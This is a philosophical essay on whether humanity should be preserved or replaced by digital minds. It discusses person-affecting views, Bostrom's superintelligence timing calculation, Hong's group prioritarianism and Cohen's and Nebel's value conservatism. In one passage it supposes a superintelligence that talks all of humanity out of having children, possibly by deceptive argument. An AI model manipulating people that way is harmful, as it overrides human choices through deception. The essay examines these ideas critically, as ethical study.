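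Slow dispossession is harder to condemn. Suppose humans lose their resources over two centuries, and this changes who is born. If the people in the last, poorest generation still have lives worth living, they are in the position of population A, and a strong theorist can't say that the policy made them worse off. People alive at each stage could complain about their own losses, but these might be very small.

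If humans are transformed gradually, the theorist asks whether the people who change are better off. An enhancement that someone chooses and enjoys benefits them, provided they are still the same person afterward.

If humanity dwindles because people freely decide to have no children, there is no victim. Torres (2025) reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Narveson therefore saw nothing bad in such a decision, even if it ended the species, and concluded that there is no obligation to keep humanity going.

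The view defeats the claim that humanity ought to step aside for the sake of digital minds that don't yet exist. But as Hong points out, it gives no more reason to create a human than to create a digital mind, so a generation deciding who should inherit the planet would need another reason to prefer human children. The protection it gives humanity is also temporary, because once digital minds exist, they are particular individuals whose losses count too.

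### Wishes for descendants

Counting living people's wishes about the future can strengthen the view. Many people want grandchildren and great-grandchildren, or want others to speak their language or carry on their work after them. If replacement thwarts these wishes, it arguably harms the people who have them, and a person-affecting theorist can count that harm without giving any weight to people who never exist.

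Economic theory offers some support for treating the end of humanity as a separate loss to the living. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models how the risk of death affects people's patience, meaning their willingness to give up something now for a later benefit. For purely selfish people, the chance of dying alone and the chance of dying along with everyone else have the same effect, since either death would prevent them from enjoying the benefit. If people also care about their descendants, the two risks affect their patience differently, because having children partly hedges against one's own death but not against extinction. The paradox is that, in the model, people who come to believe extinction is more likely become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

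The model describes how people with such concerns would behave, but whether a thwarted wish makes a life go worse depends on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, a thwarted wish harms people only by disappointing them, so a replacement that happened after everyone now alive had died, and that none of them had ever suspected, would harm none of them. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, a wish can be thwarted after the person who had it has died, and some philosophers think this is bad for that person. The repair works only if something like this second account is true.

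If we accept that account, the repair covers more of the dwindling case than it first seems to. People who don't want to raise children may still want humanity to continue, just as someone who never goes to the local theatre can want it to survive. If most of the last generation felt this way, the end of humanity would thwart their wishes, even though their own choices had brought it about. The theorist would then have a reason to encourage and support anyone willing to have children. But if the last generation is entirely content to see digital minds take over, the repair doesn't help, because their wishes aren't thwarted.

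A theorist who counts people's wishes for humanity to continue must also count opposing wishes. Some successionists long for digital descendants, and a ban on building them would thwart that wish. The case for humanity therefore depends on how many people want it to continue and how strongly.

The repair also gives people's desires an odd role. Most people who hope that humanity will survive do so because they think its survival matters, whether or not they hope for it. The repair treats this conviction as a preference, to be weighed against preferences for cheaper energy or a longer life. The resulting reason to keep humanity disappears if people change their minds. A conservative who thinks that valuable things can themselves suffer a loss, whatever anyone wants, would not have this problem.

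### Gambling with everyone's life

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed recent application of the person-affecting approach to AI. Bostrom asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, if only the interests of people now alive count. The answer depends on how large a risk of human extinction these people should accept for the sake of much longer lives. He does not argue for replacement, and he leaves out the welfare of digital minds.

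Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day without it, and everyone now alive eventually will. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is roughly 0.07 per cent, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

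Let *x* be the probability that a launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1 per cent. At a risk of exactly 97 per cent, the expected remaining life is 3 per cent of 1,400 years, or 42 years, which narrowly beats 40. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. If the launch brought people only 20 extra years of ordinary quality, it would fall to 33.3 per cent.

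The arithmetic is correct, but it treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value extra years this way, and notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore builds more cautious models. But even quite a strong adjustment leaves the tolerable risk high. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its remaining length, the tolerable risk in the simple calculation would still be about 83 per cent.

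Safety research might reduce the risk over time, so delaying the launch is also an option. Bostrom therefore calculates how long to wait, weighing the fall in risk against the deaths that occur in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and shrinks by a tenth of its current level each year, and the future is not discounted, the best delay is 9.4 years, according to the tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Under his formula, the chance that launching would kill everyone would by then be about 19 per cent. Waiting longer would reduce it further, but the additional deaths before the launch would outweigh that benefit.

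Earlier generations would have faced a similar calculation if anyone had offered them a credible chance of living 1,400 years. If they had acted on it, human history might well have ended with one of those generations. A strong person-affecting theorist can't count this against the gamble, because the people who would otherwise have been born later would never have existed and so would have lost nothing.

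In an opening note to the forum version of the paper, Bostrom writes that other important factors must be considered before deciding which timeline is best overall. He also states in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". In discussing it online, he has said that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct or as the one he endorses overall. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that examining the components separately is useful.

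These disclaimers do not satisfy the mathematician Haggstrom, who in *Full speed ahead!* calls Bostrom's statement of his assumptions "a kind of deniability clause". He fears that policymakers will take the conclusion literally and that Bostrom can then say he was only exploring an assumption. Bostrom has conceded that people may well quote the paper loosely. There is nothing wrong with working out the consequences of views one doesn't hold, as philosophers often do, but Bostrom also advises moving quickly towards the capability and being ready for a brief pause before full deployment. It is fair to ask how much of that advice would still hold if future generations counted.

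Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, though he doesn't require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that the patient decides about surgery, and that an analysis of the odds can inform the decision whoever makes it. That is a reasonable defence of analysing the odds, but it doesn't show that a company or a government may act on the result. Consent should also matter a good deal to someone whose moral view centres on what happens to particular people.

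Another objection starts from Bostrom's footnote saying that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In the simple calculation, then, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second deal. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves about 240 million survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom has replied that the simple calculation was meant to show only that taking the gamble raises life expectancy when the risk is below 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people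 care how unequal the results are. Both differences are real, but neither comes from counting expected years of life, so they support the critics' view that the count leaves out much of what matters.

### Do wishes for humanity's survival change the sum?

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom considers people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want. Bostrom does discuss concern for others. He says a grandparent might prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but the grandchild might prefer an earlier one for the sake of the grandparent, and he expects these concerns to roughly cancel out. Haggstrom replies that he also cares about future generations, whom this argument leaves out because it covers only people already alive.

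The wish for the world not to end belongs to living people, so anyone who thinks welfare includes the satisfaction of desires should count it among those people's interests. Bostrom seems too quick to assign it to a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction.

Its effect on the sum is easy to estimate. Suppose that someone values humanity's survival as much as *k* extra years of their own life, and that humanity is certain to survive if nobody launches. Launching is then worthwhile for them only if

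*(1 − x) × (1,400 + k) > 40 + k*

If they care about humanity as much as about their own remaining 40 years, the tolerable risk falls only from 97 to 94 per cent. For it to fall to 10 per cent, *k* would have to be 12,200 years. Few people care about humanity that much compared with themselves, so on these figures the wish for descendants does little to reduce the risk they would accept.

The result depends heavily on how much a person values a very long life. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as the 40 they already expect would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent on selfish grounds. If they also valued humanity's survival as much as their own remaining life, their limit would be 33 per cent, or 10 per cent if they valued it eight times as much. Caring about humanity's survival can therefore lower the risk people would accept considerably, but mainly for those who place little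 value on the extra centuries.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process involves suffering or cuts lives short. On a further-loss view, humanity's absence afterwards is also bad. The two sides disagree about the last deaths in a catastrophe. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent, because only the death of everyone destroys the whole future. An equivalence theorist thinks the last 1 per cent of deaths are exactly as bad as any other 1 per cent.

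Torres holds an equivalence view "with some qualifications". Like Bostrom's calculation, it leaves out the loss of everyone who might have lived later. Torres still favours strong efforts to prevent extinction, because the death of more than eight billion people would be worse than anyone can properly imagine. Extinction might also bring a kind of suffering that no ordinary disaster does, because people could no longer comfort each other with the thought that it isn't the end of the world.

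Bostrom would presumably reply that those eight billion people are going to die anyway. An equivalence theorist need not find this decisive. The view identifies which losses count, but it doesn't require adding up expected years of life, and it is compatible with a rule against exposing people to a large risk of death without their agreement.

An equivalence theorist has much less to say against a peaceful end to humanity. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone that having children is wrong, so humanity dies out over 120 years. If the arguments were good and nobody was coerced, equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection. By contrast, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though he saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy.

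Torres's example also shows the weakness of relying on people's wishes. The superintelligence doesn't thwart anyone's desire for descendants, because it removes the desire first. A person-affecting theorist can object if it does this by deception, and would have good reason to suspect it. A system that could talk eight billion people out of having children could probably do so as easily with bad arguments as with good ones, and the people it persuaded would struggle to tell which it had used.

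## Priority for the worse-off group

Person-affecting views give people no more reason to have human children than to build digital minds. Hong wants a theory that favors having human children. He also wants it to appeal to people who think only welfare matters, so that they too can oppose replacement. His theory, Group Prioritarianism, gives extra weight to benefits that go to groups with less welfare.

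### The polar bears

Suppose people could either set up a reserve where 100 polar bears would each enjoy 5 units of welfare a year, or destroy the habitat and build a shopping mall that would give 1,000 humans 1 extra unit each. The mall would produce 1,000 units and the reserve only 500, but Hong suggests that building the mall may still seem worse.

Hong explains the judgment about polar bears by arguing that they have very little welfare as a group, so welfare does more good when it goes to them. A more obvious explanation is that biodiversity has value of its own. Hong also uses group welfare to explain two other judgments. One is that when two job candidates are equally qualified and equally well off, it may do more good to hire the one from a historically marginalised group. The other is that it may be better to pay reparations to a group that has since caught up with its former oppressors.

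The bear example is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Many people who would protect the bears would also object to bulldozing the last wild site of a rare orchid, which has no welfare. If both reactions have the same source, that source can't be concern for the welfare of groups.

### The formula

Hong measures how good a world is by adding up the contributions of its groups:

*overall good = g(welfare of digital minds) + g(welfare of humans)*

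Here *g* is an increasing, concave function, so each extra unit of welfare adds some good, but less than the one before.

Ordinary prioritarians apply the curve to each individual separately, so every new digital mind starts at the steep end of its own curve. They must therefore accept Beneficent Replacement, which swaps each happy human for ten far happier digital minds. Putting a ceiling on each curve doesn't avoid this conclusion. Stroppa's *The Monstrous Conclusion* defends a theory on which the importance of one individual's welfare approaches a limit but never reaches it. This prevents a single enormously happy being from outweighing billions of people, but it doesn't limit the combined contribution of many individuals, so billions of happy digital minds could still outweigh humanity.

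Hong's formula applies one curve to all the digital minds together, so once there are enough of them, ten more add less good than one human does. The bears benefit in the same way. If *g* is the square root and humanity already has a million units of welfare, the mall adds about 0.5 to the overall good, while the reserve adds about 22.

### How much humans would get

Suppose that digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from the same resources as humans do. If humans have *x* per cent of all resources and *g* is the square root, the overall good is

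*√x + √(1,000 × (100 − x))*

At the best division, a slightly larger share would do equal good for either group. This happens when the digital minds' share is 1,000 times the human share, so humans get about 0.1 per cent. If digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.01 per cent. But if *g* is a logarithm, each group gets half, no matter how efficient the digital minds are. Multiplying by 1,000 inside a logarithm only adds a constant, which doesn't change the best division.

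Hong uses the square root because it is simple, and nothing in his theory requires it. As *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for humans and AI, explains, economists often use a family of concave functions in which a parameter, *p*, sets how much priority the worse off receive. A few values show how much depends on the choice:

| *p* | Human share if digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient | Human share if they are 10,000 times as efficient |
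|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.75 (fourth root) | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 99.0% |

When *p* is above 1, humans get more as digital minds become more efficient, because humans would otherwise fall further behind. Without an independent way to choose *p*, the theory supports giving humans almost any share, from very little to nearly everything.

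The square root also gives only a very weak reason to keep humans. The best division scores 316.39, and giving everything to digital minds scores 316.23, a difference of about one part in 2,000. If keeping humans created a one in a thousand risk of losing the digital civilisation, someone who maximised expected value on this scale should let digital minds replace humanity.

The factor of 1,000 is only a supposition. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, many respondents doubted that individual minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would appear within ten years of the first digital mind. But Hong's figure is for welfare per unit of resources, so large numbers of moderately happy minds could also reach it if each used few resources.

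### Sharing the world

At an efficiency of 10,000, Hong's formula gives the same division as the compromise Shulman and Bostrom suggested, which he finds striking. The match is a coincidence, because they chose their figure as an illustration and did not derive it from a theory of value. They also offered the human share as a hedge, while on Hong's theory giving humans that share makes the world better.

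The guest commentary in AI Frontiers complains that under this compromise "AIs get the cosmos and humans get to live in a terrarium". Whether that is fair depends on which resources humans get. The energy in 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would roughly match what humanity uses today, but 0.01 per cent of the Earth's land is about the size of Montenegro. Humans could live very well if digital minds took most of their share from elsewhere in the solar system, and very badly if the two sides divided every resource in the same ratio. The commentary's more serious complaint is that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs.

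To make the arrangement last, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. They then ask whether this would be fair to those minds, testing each rule by imagining it applied to humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit how many they made. If people could copy themselves, societies would stop anyone from winning elections by making the most copies. So similar limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory. Shulman and Bostrom also compare the human share to the support that societies give minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

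Designing minds to accept the arrangement is harder to defend, since many people would object to parents who engineered a child's genes to make it deferential. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a well-designed mind might have no buried desires that those preferences would frustrate. That may show that the minds wouldn't suffer, but their consent still isn't good evidence that the division is fair, because the designers could have obtained the same consent to any division. If Hong is right, the digital majority would have a better reason to honour the human share, since the world would be worse without it.

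### Creating new groups

Applying a concave function to each group's welfare can make oppression count as an improvement. Suppose a single group has 1,000 units of welfare, and the majority begins to oppress bald people slightly, creating two groups with 500 and 499 units. Total welfare has fallen, but if *g* is the square root, the overall good rises from about 31.6 to 44.7. Hong rightly calls this implication ridiculous.

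Hong uses the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, which makes populations containing different groups incomparable, to avoid the problem. Adapting Narveson's slogan, he favours making groups happy but is neutral about making happy groups.

Hong also needs the principle for the case against replacement. In a draft of the paper, which he posted online as FSH, he imagines replacing each human with ten digital minds that form a new group. On the square-root formula, 100 humans in one group contribute 10 to the overall good, while 100 such digital groups would contribute over 3,000. If one could compare these worlds, replacement would look even better. The principle rules out the comparison, so the new minds make the world neither better nor worse.

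In the published paper, Hong adds that this version of the argument is moot, because people would have to treat each set of ten minds completely differently to make it a separate group. That dismissal seems too quick, because Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's, and designers could create such differences deliberately.

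A serious problem with the principle is that, if worlds with different groups are incomparable, forming a group by oppressing bald people makes the world neither better nor worse. Hong admits that this is unsavoury. He considers a weaker principle on which the effect on groups is only one of several things that matter. The fall in total welfare could then make the oppression bad, but a huge rise in total welfare could also make replacement good. He keeps the strong principle to rule out that second result.

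This view also protects humanity less than one might hope. Hong compares three futures: humans alone, humans together with digital minds, and digital minds after humans have died out. He counts the human group as existing in all three because humans have already lived. Sharing the world and replacing humanity therefore involve the same two groups, and he can say that replacement is worse. But a future with humans alone has one group fewer, which makes it incomparable with the other two, so he can't say that replacement is worse than building no digital minds.

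### Which groups count

Hong's theory would become ordinary prioritarianism if everyone belonged to a separate group, and something like total utilitarianism if humans and digital minds formed one group. Both views favour replacement, so his defence of humanity depends on where he draws the line between groups.

Hong suggests that groups matter when membership helps explain large differences in welfare. Race and gender often explain such differences, and so would being human rather than a super-beneficiary, but having a surname that begins with K doesn't. A critic might propose the group of everyone with exactly as much welfare as Bob, since membership in some sense explains how well off they are. Hong replies that this group isn't relevant, because nobody thinks a benefit does more good because it goes to one of its members.

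Hong therefore identifies groups partly by asking which distributions seem better. He compares this method to David Lewis's account of statements about what would have happened. For Lewis, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours among those where A happens. Hong argues that people can't measure similarity independently and have to judge it by which of these statements seem true. In the draft, he doubts that a good theory of groups is possible.

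The comparison shows that a theory can be useful without defining all its terms. But successionists think that giving resources to humans instead of digital minds makes the world worse. If such judgments determine which groups count, Hong's theory can organise the convictions of people who already want to keep humanity but gives successionists little reason to share them.

The number of groups also matters greatly. Hong allows that minorities such as Cantonese speakers in China can count as separate groups even if they are no worse off than others. Suppose the speakers of each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages formed an equal group, and all digital minds formed one. With the square root and an efficiency of 1,000, humans would get 87.5 per cent of resources, compared with 0.1 per cent if they formed a single group. With one human group and 1,000 equal digital groups, humans would get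 about 0.0001 per cent.

### Ancient Egypt

Derek Parfit objected to ranking worlds by average welfare because the average includes people who died long ago. As Grill (2023) puts it in *The Sum of Averages*, a discovery about how well the ancient Egyptians lived could reveal that a birth today makes the world worse, even though it had seemed to improve it.

Hong accepts that his theory faces a similar problem. Suppose an Egyptian and a non-Egyptian are equally well off, and someone has a chocolate bar to give away. If ancient Egypt had a golden age, the Egyptians may have more welfare as a group, so the theory implies that the bar should go to the non-Egyptian. Hong replies that on his theory history never makes it bad to benefit someone or to prolong a group's existence. He also thinks sensitivity to history is an advantage, because it explains why reparations can still be due after two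 groups have become equal.

The reply about reparations is doubtful, because reparations compensate for a wrong. If one group was poor centuries ago because of drought, its neighbours don't owe its descendants chocolate. Grill also raises the more general worry that it seems implausible for a person's life to be worth less because their brother is happy. This worry applies to Hong too. Grill finds it convincing for people who already exist but less so for future people, whose lives he thinks may have value only collectively.

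Counting history also changes Hong's sums. Let *H* be the welfare that humans have already had, on a scale where they could get 100 units from all the resources that remain. With the square root and an efficiency of 1,000, the best human share becomes

*(100 − 1,000H) / 1,001 per cent*

which falls to zero when *H* is 0.1. So if past humans have already had a thousandth of the welfare that humans could get from everything left, the theory recommends giving humans nothing more. Past welfare would be negligible beside a vast future in space, but it might not be if civilisation stayed on Earth and lasted only 100,000 years.

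*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that if the population unaffected by present choices is large enough, average utilitarianism and many similar theories give the same advice as some theory that adds up the value of each life.

### Humans, or whoever is worse off?

Hong's theory favours humans only when they have less total welfare than digital minds. The first few digital minds will have far less welfare as a group than humanity does, so the theory will give them the extra weight.

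Comparing groups by total welfare can also give implausible answers about which group is worse off. Hong imagines a few extremely happy royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The masses may have more total welfare, so the royals can count as the worse-off group, and the theory can favour adding one royal with a merely acceptable life over doubling the welfare of everyone in the masses. Fairness rules for algorithms usually avoid this problem. Those described in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) compare each group's expected utility, which doesn't rise just because the group is large.

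Hong considers measuring a group's welfare differently, so that extra members count for less once the group is large. He also considers accepting the result, because a theory that always favoured the group with the lowest average welfare might give everything to insects. He regards his own theory as a reasonable middle ground between that and always favouring the group with the highest average, which would give everything to super-beneficiaries.

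Unlike person-affecting views, priority for the worse-off group can give a reason to want some human births in the dwindling case, provided past welfare doesn't already use up the human share. But on the square-root version, a population about as small as the one Shiller was willing to keep anyway would satisfy that reason.

The theory also gives no weight to what the people in that population are like. Suppose engineers could redesign human beings to need little food, feel constant delight and have no interest in music or family. If the redesigned people still counted as human and had more welfare, the formula would favour filling the human share with them. That would leave no room for people as they are now, whom the share was meant to protect.

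## Keeping what is valuable even when something better could replace it

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, begins with particular things that already exist, rather than with the welfare of groups, as Hong does. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. If this value conservatism is right and applies to humanity, it would support the preservation premise.

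### What Cohen wanted to keep

Cohen was a socialist who thought political conservatism conserves injustice, and he limited his own conservatism to matters other than justice. His essay arose from a proposal that his Oxford college, All Souls, accept outside funding. According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's writings, others persuaded Cohen to replace All Souls with a fictional college, for fear that critics would mock the argument as special pleading by a member of an elite institution. Otsuka restored All Souls after Cohen's death, remarking that this preserved something valuable that might otherwise be lost.

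Of the three conservative attitudes Cohen describes, the one he discusses most is valuing a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the value it contains. He imagines someone who happily replaces a fine statue with a slightly better one, although making the new statue means destroying the old. Cohen thinks this person mistreats the old statue by regarding it as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, compares the attitude to love. Someone who loves a friend doesn't replace her after meeting a person with the same virtues and a better temper.

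People also value things because of their own relation to them. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) mentions Cohen's favourite pencil eraser, which he didn't consider especially valuable. Anyone might have a reason to save the statue, but a stranger would have reason to save the eraser only for Cohen's sake.

Cohen's remaining idea is that people must accept some things as given and shouldn't try to shape everything to their own purposes. He calls the wish for mastery over everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane". He imagines a man who gradually replaces his flesh with artificial parts, and recalls Jesus in the garden of Gethsemane, who asks God to spare him and then accepts God's will.

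Cohen considered this idea too deep to explore in the essay. McPherson tries to develop it and thinks it underlies the other two. He argues that if people treat everything as open to change, nothing outside their own wishes can give them a reason to wish for one thing over another. That may be true, but it doesn't settle which things people should leave alone. Smallpox was also part of the world as people found it, and McPherson agrees that they should correct what is evil in that world.

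### Cherishing and regret

Cohen's argument for the bias starts from the premise that a thing valuable for its own sake is worth cherishing. To regard a thing as worth cherishing, a person must see some reason to regret its destruction as such. Someone who cares only about the amount of value in the world never sees such a reason, because an equally good replacement would leave that amount unchanged. So anyone who recognises that valuable things deserve cherishing must care about the things as well as their value. Cohen concludes that people are right to favour the valuable things that already exist.

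He supports the step about regret with an observation about how people talk. A collector can say that she will value her Tintoretto until something better comes along. If she says she will *cherish* it until then, she may be predicting her own behaviour correctly, but she has not decided to cherish the painting.

A utilitarian will probably reject the earlier premise that everything valuable deserves to be cherished. Nobody could cherish every valuable thing, so the premise is easier to accept if it means only that cherishing would be a fitting response. A utilitarian can still reply that cherishing is a useful habit that makes lives go better, and that nothing about the objects themselves makes it fitting.

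Stronger reasons can outweigh Cohen's bias. He admits that conservatives give up some value in order to keep things that have value, but he doesn't say how much it is reasonable to give up. Quigley suggests picturing the bias as a multiplier. A moderate conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, while a multiplier of 3 would be indefensible. With a multiplier of 1.2, a town would refuse to exchange its statue for one that is 10 per cent better but would accept one that is 50 per cent better. Each of Hong's swaps replaces one unit of welfare with a thousand. A defender of humanity who relies on Cohen therefore needs either a far stronger bias than the one that makes Cohen's examples attractive or a reason to be more conservative about humanity than about statues.

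### Nebel's three conservatisms

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three views about why people should keep existing things. He calls Cohen's view existential conservatism, which holds that if an existing thing has final value, people have reason to preserve it even when they could replace it with something equally good or better. Cohen wrote of intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself, but Nebel thinks final value fits better, because a dress of Princess Diana's may be worth keeping for its own sake even though it is valuable only because she wore it.

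Nebel agrees with Cohen that people should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but he doubts that this justifies a bias towards existing things. Suppose someone loses one of Diana's dresses while acquiring another that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. She might accept the exchange without much regret, but that wouldn't mean she saw the dresses as mere containers of value. Quigley similarly argues that someone can care about particular things without being conservative. He borrows the example of a painter called Jill from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Jill loves making particular new pictures and has no interest in maximising beauty, so she might destroy one of her old pictures to paint a new one that she knows will be worse.

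Existential conservatism also seems to cover too much. Few people think they have reason to preserve a sandcastle or a chalk drawing forever. Cohen says it is in the nature of bonfires and shooting stars to disappear. Nebel replies that if people let a drawing fade because keeping it would spoil its value, they seem to care more about the value than the drawing. Pleasant sensations raise a similar problem, because they are good for their own sake, yet nobody minds losing one for another that feels slightly better.

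Existential conservatism also has difficulty with things that are already lost. Nebel imagines that All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If the college could reverse these changes the next day, Cohen would surely want it to. But existential conservatism gives people a reason to keep the new college as it is, if it has any final value. Quigley objects that the example is too easy, since the new All Souls is presumably worse than the old one and that alone would justify the reversal. He thinks the problem remains when the two are equally good, and he reports that Cohen accepted the implication and saw it as a shortcoming. This is awkward for opponents of replacement, because the principle would support keeping a valuable successor once it had replaced humanity.

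On Scheffler's view, which Nebel calls attitudinal conservatism, the reason to preserve something depends on people's attitudes. People have this reason if they value the thing and it is worth valuing. Scheffler argues that valuing a thing involves being attached to it, and that people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with. Since nobody is acquainted with a replacement that doesn't yet exist, nobody can yet value it as they value the original. This explains why people regret losing a thing even when its replacement is just as good. The view also accommodates fleeting things such as chalk drawings, which people may value partly for the way they fade.

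Nebel finds this view more plausible but incomplete. He doesn't value opera, Slavic literature or his reader's children, but he thinks he has some reason to preserve them all. He thinks he should prevent their loss, if he easily can, even if the replacements would eventually suit the people who value them very slightly better, so that those people gained overall. His reason therefore doesn't seem to depend on the loss harming those people. People may also have reason not to destroy ecosystems or great works of art that nobody values, or planets too far away for anyone to be acquainted with.

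Nebel's own proposal, object-affecting conservatism, starts from the claim that a person has what he calls status-value, which means that she is worth caring about for her own sake. Things can also go better or worse *for* her, and anyone who recognises her status-value has reason to want them to go better. Nebel rejects the view that value is a quantity, like mass, that people merely contain. On that view, replacing a person with an equally happy person loses no value, just as replacing a three-gram object with another three-gram object loses no mass.

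Nebel allows that other things may both have status-value and benefit from continuing to exist. If so, that gives people reason to preserve them, even if they could be replaced with things no less worth caring about. A magnificent new statue, for example, would not benefit the one it replaced.

The two conditions deal with several of the awkward cases. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but it isn't worth caring about for its own sake, so nobody has reason to preserve it. Pleasure matters for the sake of whoever feels it and has no status-value of its own. It may be bad for a chalk drawing to be washed away before the artist meant it to fade, yet no better for it to last a thousand years.

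Much depends on whether inanimate things can fare well or badly. Nebel points out that dumping radioactive waste in an ecosystem seems bad for it, and bulldozing it seems worse. Likewise, chipping a sculpture seems bad for it, and grinding it to powder seems worse. But people also say that dirty oil is bad for an engine without thinking anyone should care for the engine's sake. Nebel prefers to include inanimate things but doesn't insist on it. Someone who thinks only sentient beings can fare well or badly can still accept his principle, but it will then protect only existing people and animals.

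### The link with person-affecting views

Object-affecting conservatism needs an explanation of why the possible new statue doesn't have as strong a claim as the old one. Nebel bases the explanation on an assumption many philosophers make about people, that it can't be better for someone to come into existence than never to exist. If she never existed, there would be no one for whom that was worse. Hong's strong person-affecting theorist relies on the same assumption. Nebel extends it to anything that can fare well or badly, so replacing an existing thing can be worse for it without being better for the thing that replaces it.

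Nebel argues that preserving a thing can be good for it even if existing can't be better for it than never existing. When we ask whether to preserve a person, we compare a longer life with a shorter one. She exists in both, and her life as a whole may go better if it continues. He thinks a friendship, too, can be better if it lasts, although the friendship isn't badly off after it ends.

On person-affecting views, the dwindling case has no victim. Nebel's extension allows for one, because a language or tradition already exists and might itself be worse off for ending. But anyone who uses the extension has to believe that such things have a good of their own.

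The principle describes only one source of reasons, so a conservative can accept others as well. If she also thinks that more welfare makes the world better, then for her, as for the weak person-affecting theorist, a large enough gain can justify the loss. If she instead agrees with Nebel that value is not an impersonal quantity, she can say that the happiness of possible successors gives nobody a reason to create them. This second view gives her much stronger grounds for opposing replacement, but it brings back the non-identity problem.

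### Does history explain Cohen's examples?

Many of the things Cohen wanted to keep are old. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that a consequentialist, who judges acts by the value of their results, can explain many cases like Cohen's without any bias towards existing things, by counting historical significance as a source of final value. A new college might have better rooms and cleverer scholars than All Souls, but it would lack the centuries of history. If that history is valuable enough, All Souls is the more valuable college, and someone who wants as much value as possible should keep it.

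Sass doesn't think this settles the matter. People may feel they have a stronger reason to preserve a historic thing than its value alone would justify. A conservative could explain the extra strength as respect for cultural heritage, or as part of a virtuous relationship with it. Sass observes that most people would see the loss of the Pyramids as a great tragedy, though the civilisation that built them is long gone.

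We can separate the two explanations by considering something with almost no history. Suppose a sculptor finished a statue yesterday, nobody else has seen it, and she can melt it down today to cast a slightly better one. Cohen's principle gives her a reason to hesitate, but Sass's consequentialist sees none. Many people would probably tell her to go ahead, which suggests that much of our reluctance to replace the artefacts in Cohen's examples comes from their history. History matters far less to our reluctance to replace people, since a newborn baby has almost none and nobody thinks it acceptable to exchange one for a slightly happier baby.

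The difference matters for replacement because a successor can acquire a history. If human institutions are worth keeping because of their history, a digital civilisation would begin at a disadvantage, but after several thousand years it would have a long history of its own. People could still regret that the human past had no continuation, but they would find it harder to argue that the world was permanently poorer.

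O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also concludes that judgments about Cohen's examples don't favour conservatism over standard theories of value, and offers a purer test called Mirrored Histories, which Quigley describes. Imagine that time extends without limit in both directions. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for equally long in both histories, but it is destroyed only in the first. Anyone who prefers the second history seems to think that losing a valuable thing is bad in a way that the amount of value can't explain.

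Such a preference might just reflect a wish to have valuable things around in one's own future. To rule this out, O'Brien supposes that the thing will exist throughout the chooser's life either way. It either came into existence just before she became conscious or will disappear just after she loses consciousness. Quigley grants that this isolates the conservative intuition but doubts that the intuition is strong enough to support Cohen's theory. Cohen claimed that every sane person is conservative to some degree, but someone would hardly seem insane for saying that the two histories were equally good because the thing lasts equally long in both.

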